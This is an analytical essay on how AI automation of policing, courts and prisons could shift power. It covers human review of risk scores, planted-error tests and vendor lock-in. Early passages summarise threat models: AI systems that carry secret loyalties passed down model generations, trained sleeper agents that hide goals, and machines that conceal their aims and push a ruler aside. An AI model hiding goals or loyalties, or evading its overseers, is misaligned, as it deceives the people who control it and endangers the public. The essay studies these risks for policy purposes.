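The company that supplies the machines might gain power instead. Forethought's researchers worry about secret loyalties, where a system appears to serve the state but works for somebody else. They imagine a chief executive who replaces his engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually an army buys a model that has it. The refusal argument applies to companies too, because engineers can object or talk to the press and their AI replacements might not.

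Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In April 2025, Forethought's researchers thought such deception was still basic and easy to detect, and that hiding it in a major system would be very hard. They expected hiding it to get easier as AI did more of the work of building AI.

Suppliers can also benefit without conspiring. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms that won their first security contract after a period of unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. The contracts also made firms three times as likely to begin exporting. This gave the firms money and new markets, not command over the police, but it also gave them a reason to want more such contracts.

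Kulveit and colleagues explain how gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone seizing power. They argue that a government serves its people partly because it depends on them in three ways. It needs taxes, which come largely from people's work, so it has a reason to keep people educated and productive. It needs people in its security forces, so it can't treat those people or the communities they come from too badly. And it needs people to write, interpret and enforce its laws, which keeps the law within human understanding and lets officials use their judgement. If AI did most of the work, most of the policing and much of the legal work, the government would depend on people less in all three ways.

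The milder outcome in "Gradual Disempowerment" is relative disempowerment. Crime and corruption fall, services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft and interpret the laws, and protests matter less because the state can predict them and doesn't need the protesters' cooperation. In the extreme version, absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival with little regard for its people, who can't understand its laws, and it treats human involvement as a source of error or a security risk.

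Their closest real example is the oil state, which can live off its exports and so has less need to listen to taxpayers. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Pensioners don't fit easily either, because they do little paid work and can't fight, yet politicians work hard to win their votes. Those votes count only if the loser leaves office, which depends on people who would refuse to help him stay, so the security tie seems to matter most of the three.

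Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, found a more everyday version of power with no clear owner. They compared six controversial AI systems used by police, armies and other authorities, including number-plate readers in the United States, face recognition vans in Britain, and a surveillance platform in China. Executives often ran the centralised systems with no formal oversight. In the fragmented ones, responsibility was spread over so many agencies and companies that it was hard to hold any of them to account. Because the study covers so few cases, all of them controversial, and relies on public sources, it can show that this happens, but not how often.

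The AI systems could also gain power themselves. A ruler might use machines to take control without realising that the machines were pursuing their own goals. Forethought suggests that such a coup could succeed at first, until the machines pushed the ruler aside. For this to happen, the machines would have to be capable of governing, able to hide their aims, and widespread enough to act on them.

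With police, courts and prisons as they are in 2026, a ruler seems most likely to gain power, because he needs the least new technology. He needs systems that follow his office's orders, which is what governments normally want to buy. He doesn't need AI systems with an undetected loyalty, or an economy that runs without workers. Gradual disempowerment requires far more automation, but it can happen without anyone abusing their office, so rules against such abuse would do little to prevent it.

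### Would people do any better?

People in uniform carried out most of the worst things that governments have done, so there is good reason to doubt that they are much of a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that even the worst regimes depended on people, which gave those people some influence, and that regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. That is true, but the collapse can come too late for the victims.

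Refusal also protects some groups much better than others, because officers are most reluctant to harm people like themselves. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, checkpoints with face recognition track the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and elsewhere an AI system alerts the authorities when it identifies one, as Tokson describes. Human officers work within that system. For a minority that the police already treat as an enemy, a machine that followed fair rules could be an improvement. The majority would lose the most from automation, because they are used to police they can trust not to shoot them.

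Another objection is that engineers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders and record every order they receive. A log can preserve a commander's exact words, which a soldier can lie about. But a log restrains a ruler only if someone he doesn't control can read it.

Many people who worry about these risks want AI that follows the law, but teaching a machine to refuse unlawful orders is hard. Forethought asks what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. In South Korea, soldiers had a few hours to decide whether to obey Yoon's martial law order, while the Constitutional Court took until April 2025 to remove him. Yoon called some ministers to his office that night and later falsified the proclamation to hide the lack of a proper cabinet meeting. A machine that checked only for the right documents might have accepted his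 order. The Seoul High Court has since said that officials are not required to follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*, but they still have to recognise which instructions are unlawful.

A narrower rule, such as "never use force to keep lawmakers out of their chamber", might work better than "obey the law" because it is much easier to write and test. The soldier at the parliament could see that the woman in front of him was unarmed without settling a constitutional question. Narrow rules will miss cases that nobody thought of, and a ruler who controls the software could delete them, so they help only if he can't change them alone.

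Machines also need people to repair them, charge them and update their software. Those people could refuse orders too, and for now they are a real check, since no police force has robots that can maintain other robots unaided. But there would be fewer of them than the officers the machines replace. If each person who knows about an illegal order independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, a leak is almost certain among 1,000 officers but only about 18% likely among 20 technicians. The exact figures mean little because real people influence each other, but a smaller group is easier to select, pay and watch.

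A technician's refusal also takes effect more slowly than a soldier's. A soldier who lowers his rifle stops the order at that moment, but when a technician walks out, the machines keep running until something breaks. That could take longer than the six hours martial law lasted in Seoul.

Rulers may fear the machines themselves. Forethought warns that if AI from one company designed most of a country's military systems, those systems might share flaws, and an attacker who found one flaw could take control of many systems at once. A mutinous general, by contrast, has to win over other officers first. A ruler who got rid of his generals would still face the guardianship dilemma, because he would have to trust his engineers and suppliers instead.

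This fear will probably slow some governments, especially those that have to buy from a foreign rival. But a ruler can reduce the danger by using several suppliers, which Forethought recommends to democracies as a way to make coups harder. He can also keep most of his human forces and add a small automated guard to counter them. Even a small guard could matter, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army could not intervene. And a ruler facing mass protests may accept a risk of hacking that he would otherwise refuse.

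## Does a human reviewer keep control?

Governments that automate policing and justice usually promise to keep a human in the loop. A reviewer with real control can correct the machine's mistakes and refuse an order that no decent officer would carry out. Most of the evidence on whether reviewers keep that control comes from risk scores, which police, prisons and courts have used for years. Spanish police and prison staff hardly ever depart from the scores. American judges often do, but in the best experiment so far the scores did not make the judge any more accurate.

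### Two ways to follow advice badly

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists who studied it in pilots distinguish two kinds of mistake. A pilot may do the wrong thing because the computer recommends it, or may miss a problem because the computer gives no warning. The second kind is harder to notice because nothing happens at the time.

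In 2023, the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc proposed a rival account called selective adherence, in which people follow advice when it suits their prejudices. In their Dutch experiments, participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform badly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. People followed an algorithm's prediction no more often than a human expert's, which is evidence against automation bias. But they were more likely to accept the prediction when the teacher came from an often-stereotyped ethnic minority. A third experiment, with civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

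The European Commission's *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports a large experiment on lending and hiring decisions in which a discriminatory AI influenced its reviewers to discriminate. Some reviewers also overrode a fair AI to suit their own preferences, so human review can make a fair system worse.

### Nineteen times in twenty

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat near Madrid, and she went to the police. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions about the case, and a program called VioGén scored it "low risk". The police accepted the score, and she went home with no further protection. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. Officials say the police accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*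 (2024), which reprints a New York Times investigation.

Spain introduced VioGén in 2007 to decide which women who report a violent partner should get scarce police protection. A high score can bring patrols, a place in a shelter and monitoring of the man. By November 2024 the system had more than 100,000 active cases, and about 85% of the women had scores indicating little risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

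*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, traces the 95% figure to a 2014 publication. Either officers have behaved the same way for a decade or people are still repeating an old number. Eticas also points out that officers may raise a score but not lower it. They can't record that they think a score is too high, so the 95% may include cases where the officer disagreed.

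Even so, officers probably raised too few scores. According to the interior ministry, about 8% of women with a "negligible" score and 14% of those with a "low" score later reported further harm. In 2021 those groups made up 45% and 42% of active cases. Together, the figures suggest that an officer with perfect foresight would have raised the score in nearly one case in ten, about twice as often as officers did. Officers could not have foreseen every case, and the figures come from different years, but they make it hard to believe that officers agreed so often because the scores were nearly always right.

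Workload partly explains this. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, and Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic added to their work. Judges are supposed to be a second check, but they sometimes rely on the same score. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

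The ministry defends the system by saying that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. The BBC also reports that the ministry rarely gives academics access to the data and that nobody has audited the algorithm independently. A 2025 reform removed the "no risk" category and made officers record more about the context of each case. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, argues that the score still anchors what the officer thinks next because it comes with a ready-made set of police measures.

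Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to help staff decide on leave and parole. Psychologists and social workers interview each prisoner every six months and enter the answers, the program estimates the risk, and a "validator" confirms or changes the result. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes an official as saying that the validators agree with the program "in 95% of cases, if not more". An analysis of 2014 data found that over four in five of its predictions of reoffending were wrong, which is not unusual for such tools.

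A risk score can still be used against a prisoner after staff override it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes several cases in which RisCanvi staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors then cited the original score to oppose parole.

### One time in four

A 95% acceptance rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often people would have agreed with the score without seeing it. An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured this. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. The researchers calculated a bail score, the Public Safety Assessment, for every case, but showed it to the judge only in randomly chosen cases.

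*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decision matched the AI's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge did not see it, and in 75.5% when the judge did. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the AI, and showing the judge the recommendation shifted about one decision in eighteen.

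| | Cases | Judge matched the score | Judge was more lenient | Judge was harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | 943 | 69.9% | 20.7% | 9.4% |
| Score shown | 948 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |

This judge stayed in control, departing from the advice in almost a quarter of the cases where it was available. But seeing the score did not make the judge significantly better at telling who would miss court or commit a new crime, and the overrides were not reliably right. Following the score every time would have been worse, mainly because the judge would have demanded bail from more people who would have behaved. These are interim results from one county. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect on decisions, with hints that the score made the judge more lenient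 towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky.

The Wisconsin baseline makes the Spanish figures look high. If a judge who hasn't seen a score agrees with it 70% of the time, two careful assessors working separately should disagree fairly often. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, found it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient (Castillo Ocaranza on his own research). That supports using RisCanvi, but two equally fallible assessors who agree 95% of the time must be making mostly the same mistakes. They may share the same information, since the validators work from answers that staff have already entered, or the validators may be following the tool. The Wisconsin and Spanish tasks differ, so comparing them can't show how much of the agreement is deference.

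American judges generally behave more like the one in Wisconsin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores in courts and found that judges often override the scores, that the scores have modest effects at most, and that there is no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score declined over time. Judges there also departed from the score as selective adherence would predict, giving longer sentences to Black defendants, although the judges may have known things that the researchers didn't.

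Some overrides do help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges in which a minority outperformed the algorithm. These judges paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, which the score did not fully capture. Weaker judges jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Giving every judge the same power to override therefore improved decisions in some courtrooms and worsened them in others.

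Judges also work under different conditions from police officers. They hold independent posts, hear from both sides and are used to disagreeing with people, while Spanish officers have victims waiting and superiors to answer to. Automated policing would probably be closer to the Spanish case.

### Checking a draft

A reviewer can compare a risk score, which is one number, with their own view, but a language model's draft may contain hundreds of statements, and its worst mistake may be an omission. If the first of the Emirates' five case-file agents drops a witness statement, the other four may never see it, and the judge gets a fluent judgment with no sign that anything is missing.

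People often fail to make even simple checks. CalMatters reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin has documented hundreds of cases in which litigants, lawyers and judges made mistakes with AI, including nearly 90 in Californian courts between August 2024 and spring 2026. One Los Angeles lawyer paid a $10,000 fine for citing cases that don't exist. These people had signed the documents, were answerable for them and could have found the errors with a quick search. The list includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often reviewers caught the same kinds of mistakes.

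As models improve, reviewers will find them harder to oversee. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) draw on a problem political scientists already know from human experts, that an agent who knows far more than the person in charge is hard to monitor or overrule. In the Chicago car-crash experiment, for example, any judge who overrode GPT-5 would have been wrong. When the model is this accurate, the reviewer is useful mainly for catching the rare unusual case or unlawful order. But someone who has approved 5,000 correct drafts in a row is badly prepared to notice either.

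### When a review becomes a signature

The time available for each case is *RH*/*N*, where *R* is the number of reviewers, *H* the hours each spends on reviews in a year, and *N* the number of cases in a year. RisCanvi had about 100 validators and affected roughly 7,713 people in 2022, according to Euronews (2024). With a review every six months, *N* is about 15,400. If each validator spends 250 hours a year on reviews, or about an hour per working day, each review gets about 97 minutes.

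The number of scores could grow tenfold, although the number of prisoners won't. The program now scores a prisoner only after staff interview them, but software that read case notes and camera alerts could produce a new score whenever something changed.

| How often each prisoner gets a score | Scores a year | Time for each | What the validator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 15,426 | 97 minutes | Read the file, question the psychologist |
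| Every two to three weeks | 154,260 | 10 minutes | Read the answers, check one or two |
| Every other day | 1,542,600 | 1 minute | Sign |

RisCanvi's full questionnaire has 43 items. At ten seconds an item, reading the answers takes about seven minutes, so a ten-minute review leaves only about three minutes to compare them with the file. In a one-minute review, the validator cannot read all the answers they are approving.

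Review becomes a formality once *RH*/*N*, the time available per score, falls below the minimum a reviewer needs to find a reason to disagree. If that minimum is 30 minutes, 100 validators can properly review 50,000 scores a year, a little over three times the present number. If the number of scores rose tenfold, keeping the original 97 minutes per score would take 1,000 validators, and few governments would automate if it meant hiring 900 more people.

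An agency short of time may let the software choose which cases a person sees, usually those with high scores. That would have missed Hemid, whose score was low. It is safer for the validators to review a random sample, such as one score in ten, at the original pace and leave the rest to the software unless a prisoner objects. This would find more errors than 154,260 rushed approvals, but it would be level four on the delegation scale, and officials would have to admit that a person no longer reviewed most prisoners' scores.

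### What a 2% override rate means

Agencies that want to show that their reviewers are paying attention often cite the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject. The rate alone is weak evidence of attention. Suppose that three agencies each process 1,000 cases.

| | Good system, alert reviewer | Poor system, idle reviewer | Poor system, busy reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
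| Machine's mistakes | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Mistakes the reviewer corrects | 18 | 20 | 125 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 2 | 0 | 125 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 25% |
| Mistakes left | 4 | 180 | 200 |

The first two agencies both report that reviewers override 2% of cases, but one leaves 45 times as many mistakes as the other. The third agency's reviewer overrides a quarter of cases and leaves the same number of mistakes as there were before the review.

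A planted-error test can tell these reviewers apart. The agency slips cases with known mistakes into the ordinary queue, along with cases it knows are right, and counts what the reviewer changes. With 20 of each, the alert reviewer should catch about 18 of the mistakes and the idle one about two. The busy reviewer should catch 12 or 13 but also wrongly change about three of the correct cases, so the test needs both kinds of case. Airports do something similar when they insert images of guns and bombs into the X-ray pictures that security staff watch.

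The test can't cover wrong predictions, because nobody knows in advance whether a particular prisoner will reoffend. An agency can plant wrong facts instead, such as another man's conviction in the file, a weapon the victim's statement doesn't mention, or a precedent that doesn't exist. It must withdraw the planted case before anyone acts on it. Reviewers who know about the tests may look harder, which would distort a research study but is what an agency wants.

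One American agency ran such a test by accident. Staff at its child-abuse hotline used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and for a time a technical fault showed some of them the wrong score. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff decisions moved closer to the scores after the agency adopted the tool, but that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had no way of knowing about the fault, so they must have been using other information about the family. This is the best evidence that ordinary officials can use a score and still resist its errors.

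### What a real review needs

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. He thinks the policies do harm because they make a faulty system look safe and let its vendor and the agency blame the human reviewer. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, told the Times that blame shifts in a similar way with VioGén, where a failure of the system is treated as "a human error".

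Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. Judging by the hotline, he seems too pessimistic about what people can do, but his remedy doesn't depend on that pessimism. An agency could meet his requirement with a planted-error test, and if its reviewers failed, it would have to fix the review or stop counting it as a safeguard.

Reviewers need more time first, and then more information. A reviewer who sees only the machine's output and the data behind it can do little except agree. The hotline staff could resist the wrong scores because they had other sources of information. Agudo suggests that officials record their own decision before they see the machine's, which would also give the agency a baseline like Dane County's. An explanation from the software is a weaker remedy. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025),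 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, questions the assumption that explanations improve oversight.

Training also helps. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) found that a version of RisCanvi improved the predictions of every group of users, and that professionals did better than laypeople. Staff may lose that skill if they only ever check the machine's work.

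Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the program safely. If a prison psychologist lowers a score and the prisoner then kills someone, the psychologist will have to explain the change, while a colleague who accepted a low score that turned out wrong can point to the program. *The algorithmic state and the abdication of human judgement*, a qualitative study of VioGén and RisCanvi, attributes officials' failure to use their own judgement to this kind of defensive caution in the civil service and to automation bias. An agency could reduce the pressure by asking staff for written reasons when they accept a score as well as when they change it, though that would take more of their time.

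Finally, reviewers need the power to stop the system as well as to change individual results. A Spanish officer can raise one woman's score, but if twenty similar women have come back injured, the officer must be able to reach someone who can suspend the scoring until experts have examined it.

The same power also matters for the political danger. Suppose a government used automated enforcement to pursue its opponents for real but trivial offences. Each file would be accurate, and a conscientious reviewer would approve it. The abuse would be visible only in the pattern of who was pursued and who wasn't across thousands of files. A reviewer who sees one case at a time could pass every planted-error test and never notice the abuse.

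## Once a system is in place, can a government go back?

A reviewer's power to stop a system does little good if the agency can't work without it. Governments do leave suppliers, and Germany's most populous state chose to leave one in November 2026, but they usually replace one program with another. They less often hand the work back to people, partly because the people who knew how to do it have often left.

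### Why leaving gets more expensive

Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs so much that a dissatisfied customer stays. A police force that wants to leave has to move its data, retrain its officers and pay for two systems until the new one works. A losing bidder can also challenge the new contract, and a defence lawyer can ask what happened to the evidence during the move. Switching makes financial sense only if the force expects to save more than the move and any legal disputes would cost.

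Going back becomes harder the longer a system is in place, because records pile up in one supplier's format, staff who remember the old way leave, and other agencies connect their own systems to it.

Suppose a force with 2,000 users pays €5 million a year, and a rival offers an equivalent system for €4 million a year on a five-year contract. Switching would save €5 million over the contract. But retraining everyone for two days would cost €1 million, and paying for both systems for six months would cost another €2 million. Each year spent with the first supplier would add €0.6 million to the cost of switching: €0.3 million to move that year's records, €0.2 million to reconnect an agency that joined that year, and €0.1 million for consultants to replace what departing staff knew.

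| Years with the first supplier | Cost of switching | Saving over five years | Discount a rival must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €3.6m | €5m | 14% |
| 3 | €4.8m | €5m | 19% |
| 5 | €6.0m | €5m | 24% |
| 10 | €9.0m | €5m | 36% |

The force has a little over three years in which it would save money by leaving. The first supplier can calculate this too, and after ten years it could raise its price from €5 million to almost €5.8 million a year, and the force would still lose money by leaving.

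A longer contract with the rival makes it easier to leave the old supplier. Over ten years, the €1 million annual saving adds up to €10 million, enough to cover even the €9 million. But the government is then committed to the new supplier for the length of the contract.

### Palantir and the German police

Some reasons to leave a system don't appear in such a calculation, and in Germany they have mattered more than price. In 2017 Hesse became the first German state to buy Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir that searches many police databases at once, and named it HessenData. *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* (Monroy, 2026) reports that Herbert Reul, interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, described his state's version as a "digital puzzle" of the weapons register, residents' registration data and police systems. It finds in minutes what investigators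 would need weeks to collect. Officers decide what to do with the results, so this is level one on the delegation scale.

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that police may analyse data automatically, but only under a law that sets clear limits. It found the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg partly unconstitutional, as Dr. Web's *Während SAP eine Milliarde investiert, kaufen fünf Länder Palantir* reports. Hamburg had not yet used the power its law granted. Hesse's police had already worked with their analysis software for six years, and the state kept the software and rewrote the law.

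Bavaria negotiated a framework contract for Palantir's software in 2022 that let other states buy it without holding their own tender, but prices would rise significantly for orders placed after the first three years. Baden-Württemberg's police signed on 20 March 2025, one day before the cut-off, according to the interior ministry's answers in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Verwendung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* (2025). The state had no law permitting the software's analysis until that November.

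The ministry put the price at about €25 million over five years, plus some €2 million for other companies' work. It refused to show members of the state parliament the contract, even under secrecy rules, citing police tactics, Palantir's trade secrets and its own duty of confidentiality under the contract. It did disclose that the five years run out whether or not the police have started using the software. Technicians were still integrating it in July 2026, according to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einführung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* (2026). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Trotz NRW-Ausstieg* reports that the state hopes to have it running by the end of the year, when more than a third of the contract term will have passed.

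According to the ministry's answers, the data stay on police servers and Palantir's staff have no independent access to them. But the ministry also says the programs are so complex that the police cannot operate them without Palantir's help when the need arises. The state therefore controls the data but depends on the company for knowledge, a distinction that debates about "sovereignty" often miss. Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, argues that such systems shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to private firms (Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*). German IT specialists also worry that Washington could order a remote shutdown, according to WNOZ's *Debatte über Polizei-Software «Hessendata» wieder im Fokus*. Suppliers and governments can also fall out without any order from a third country, as Anthropic and the Pentagon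 did over permitted uses of Anthropic's models.

For years, ministers who disliked this dependence said they had no choice. In July 2026 Baden-Württemberg's ministry wrote that no product on the market met all its requirements and would be ready soon. In September Roman Poseck, Hesse's interior minister, estimated that rivals needed two to three years to catch up, and that the police would then have to run both systems for one to two years (Rath (2026), in *Hessen*). On that estimate Hesse could not leave before 2029, although its contract ends in 2027.

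Two months later, after a Europe-wide tender, North Rhine-Westphalia gave the work to a Palantir rival, Celonis, a Munich company best known for software that traces a firm's orders from purchasing to delivery. The contract runs for up to seven years on cheaper terms, though the ministry has not published the price, according to Reuters' *Kein Palantir* (2026). Monroy puts the state's total bill for Palantir at €39 million. About 1,700 officers had access to the old system, and Celonis promises that the police can run the new one with their own staff, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Umstrittene Polizeisoftware*.

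Palantir replied that German lives and freedom could now depend on "unproven applications" that can't compete outside Germany. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Polizeisoftware in NRW* points out that it offered no evidence for this. Palantir also accused politicians of confusing digital sovereignty with a supplier's German origin, and said that it had not bid in any German security tender since 2022, partly for this reason. The point about origin is fair, because a company in Munich can lock in a customer as firmly as one in the United States. The promise that the police can run the system themselves matters more than where the supplier is based.

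"Unproven" is also fair for now. Celonis presented its police software only in October 2026, and this is the software's first German order. The Palantir contract ends in October 2027, which gives North Rhine-Westphalia eleven months for a change that Poseck thought would take years. It won't be clear until then whether that is enough time.

Other Palantir customers are staying a little longer. Bavaria expects to extend its contract by a year when it ends in April 2027, and can do so up to four times, according to Bayerische Staatszeitung. Baden-Württemberg's cabinet has decided not to renew after 2030. France's domestic intelligence service is moving to a French company, ChapsVision, but its Palantir contract continues until 2028.

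None of these governments plans to give up automated analysis. Reul said he had always made clear that he would not take the technology away from investigators again. North Rhine-Westphalia's revised police law lifts a ban on AI and allows software to look for patterns that nobody has asked about. Tom Jennissen of the civil rights group Digital Society told the newspaper *nd* that the core problem was automated processing itself, and that switching to a different company would not necessarily improve matters.

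### One company's cameras, weapons and records

In the United States, police often become more dependent on a vendor when it bundles its products. Axon, which makes the Taser and the report-drafting software that many American officers use, sells cameras, weapons, storage, drones and AI in a single contract.

Travis County, Texas, agreed in December 2026 to pay Axon nearly $93 million over eight years in a deal that merges several older contracts. It covers deputies' cameras and Tasers, drones, equipment to watch the airspace around county jails, and transcription tools for both prosecutors and public defenders. County staff expect to save about $63 million, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Travis County Commissioners approve new law enforcement tech contract*. But if the county became unhappy with the transcription tools, it would also be reconsidering its weapons and cameras, because they are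 now part of the same deal.

A government's choice of supplier can also depend on its neighbours' choices. Walker, a city in Michigan, is cancelling its contracts with two companies and moving their work to Axon for $3.65 million over seven and a half years. The police chief said the county sheriff's partnership with Axon had made the deal possible because the two could share a records system. Even after the cancellations, Walker will pay around $210,000 a year more than before, according to FOX 17's *Walker approves contract with Axon*. CBS News' *Baltimore police to get upgraded body-worn cameras, Tasers* reports that Baltimore's leaders cited compatibility with existing equipment when they approved a ten-year, $153 million contract.

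Police equipment can gain new functions after a government buys it. Tempe, Arizona, cancelled its number-plate readers and then bought car cameras from Axon. The cameras can't read plates, but Axon can upgrade them to do so through a subscription (ABC15's *Tempe approves multi-million dollar deal to consolidate police technology agreements*).

Renewing its contract could more than double Denver's average annual spending. The first contract was worth $22 million over ten years, or $2.2 million a year. In December 2025 a council committee backed a replacement worth up to $27 million over five years, or up to $5.4 million a year, according to Colorado Politics' *Council will consider $27M contract for Denver police body cameras, tasers* (2025). Some of the increase pays for newer Tasers and cameras for three departments, but it's unclear from the totals how much is a higher price for the same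 thing.

The contracts are less one-sided than critics suggest. Under Axon's *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement* (2026), all sales are final except for warranty returns or where the law requires a refund. An agreement published by the City of Santa Ana, in California, gives a departing customer 180 days to download its files at no extra charge, after which Axon deletes them. That is generous for a small department but tight for one with ten years of video and pending murder trials. Clackamas County in Oregon merged several five-year contracts into one ten-year contract but can leave with thirty days' notice if its funding fails. Fort Bend County (2026) in Texas struck out automatic renewal. So customers can bargain, though a clause about lost funding doesn't help a county that has the money and wants a different supplier.

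Competition for the first contract is weaker than the tender rules imply. The City of Miami Springs (2023), in Florida, exempted its purchase from competitive bidding because it considered Axon the only provider of the equipment. In 2020, American antitrust officials challenged Axon's purchase of Vievu, a rival camera maker. Axon replied that Vievu was failing and would not have survived alone, and the officials dropped the case in 2023.

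City managers make the best argument for long contracts. Saline, Michigan, extended its deal to 2036 because its manager expected prices to keep rising and thought rivals' cameras were worse (Rosentreter, *Saline City Council Approves Body Camera Contract Continuation*, 2026). Fort Pierce, Florida, will pay about $1 million a year for five years and only about 3% more in each of the next five if it renews (WQCS, *Fort Pierce approves $10 million contract for updated police equipment*, 2026). Such a price cap would have stopped the supplier in the invented example above from exploiting its position, but it wouldn't help a city that wanted something Axon didn't sell. In Covington, Kentucky, where commissioners replaced a five-year contract with a ten-year one, a resident asked, "Maybe we do need this, but what if someone's better at it?" (WVXU, *Covington will get AI, tasers and a drone from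 Axon*, 2026).

### Losing the skill as well as the supplier

An agency can end its dependence on a company by changing suppliers, but that does not restore the skills its staff had before they used the software, and no contract covers restoring them.

Patrick Schlüter, who leads a police union in North Rhine-Westphalia, told the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger that individual human research could not begin to replace the analysis platform. He may well be right, because the volume of data has grown along with the tools for searching it. But that means the state has replaced Palantir and still needs something like it. If Celonis's software works as promised, the police will regain the skill of running their system, but not the skill of investigating without one.

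Suppose an agency has 300 people who can assess a case by hand. It stops training new ones when the software arrives, and 8% leave each year. About 198 remain after five years and 130 after ten, and by then they have not practised for a decade. The agency can buy a new program in a year. Training a police officer takes about three years in Germany, training a good judge takes much longer, and the trainees need experienced people to learn from.

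Michigan cut its unemployment agency's staff by about a third around the time it automated fraud detection in 2013. When the automated findings turned out to be wrong, the agency had far fewer people to check them.

### Four systems that went wrong, and how they ended

Governments began automating harsh decisions before they had modern AI, and some of those systems harmed large numbers of people. Four of these systems are especially well documented.

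| | People harmed | First clear warning | When the practice stopped | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | December 2014, before it began | November 2019 | Checks against payslips, later employers' payroll data |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | More than 40,000 parents | 2017 | 2019–2020 | Repayment in proportion to the error; the benefit itself continued |
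| MiDAS, Michigan | About 40,000 falsely accused of fraud | April 2015, a federal lawsuit | August 2015 | Staff decisions, using the same software |
| Horizon, Britain | More than 900 people convicted | 2003 | About 2015 | An end to Post Office prosecutions; the same software |

Robodebt compared the income people had reported to Australia's benefits agency with their yearly income in tax records. The software spread the yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months unemployed appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly reported nothing. The agency sent the person a letter and demanded money unless they could disprove the figure. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year, whereas the automated system sent 20,000 letters a week at its height.

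Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way would be unlawful without a change in the law. From 2017 some members of the appeals tribunal rejected the debts, but the government did not challenge those rulings in a higher court and the tribunal did not publish them, so they set no precedent. When a nurse named Madeleine Masterton sued, the agency reduced her debt to zero, which removed the reason for her case. Deanna Amato continued her case after the agency cancelled her debt, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt was invalid. It later refunded about A$750 million, and a Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023.

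In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a model scored claims for risk of fraud from 2013, at times using Dutch citizenship as a factor. Officials investigated people with high scores without knowing what had raised them. Under the prevailing reading of the law, a parent who had failed to pay a few hundred euros of their own share could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the agency, and one of its own lawyers advised it to compensate parents, but her superiors ignored the advice. A lawyer for the parents, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pursuing the matter. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. After a parliamentary inquiry, the government resigned in January 2021.

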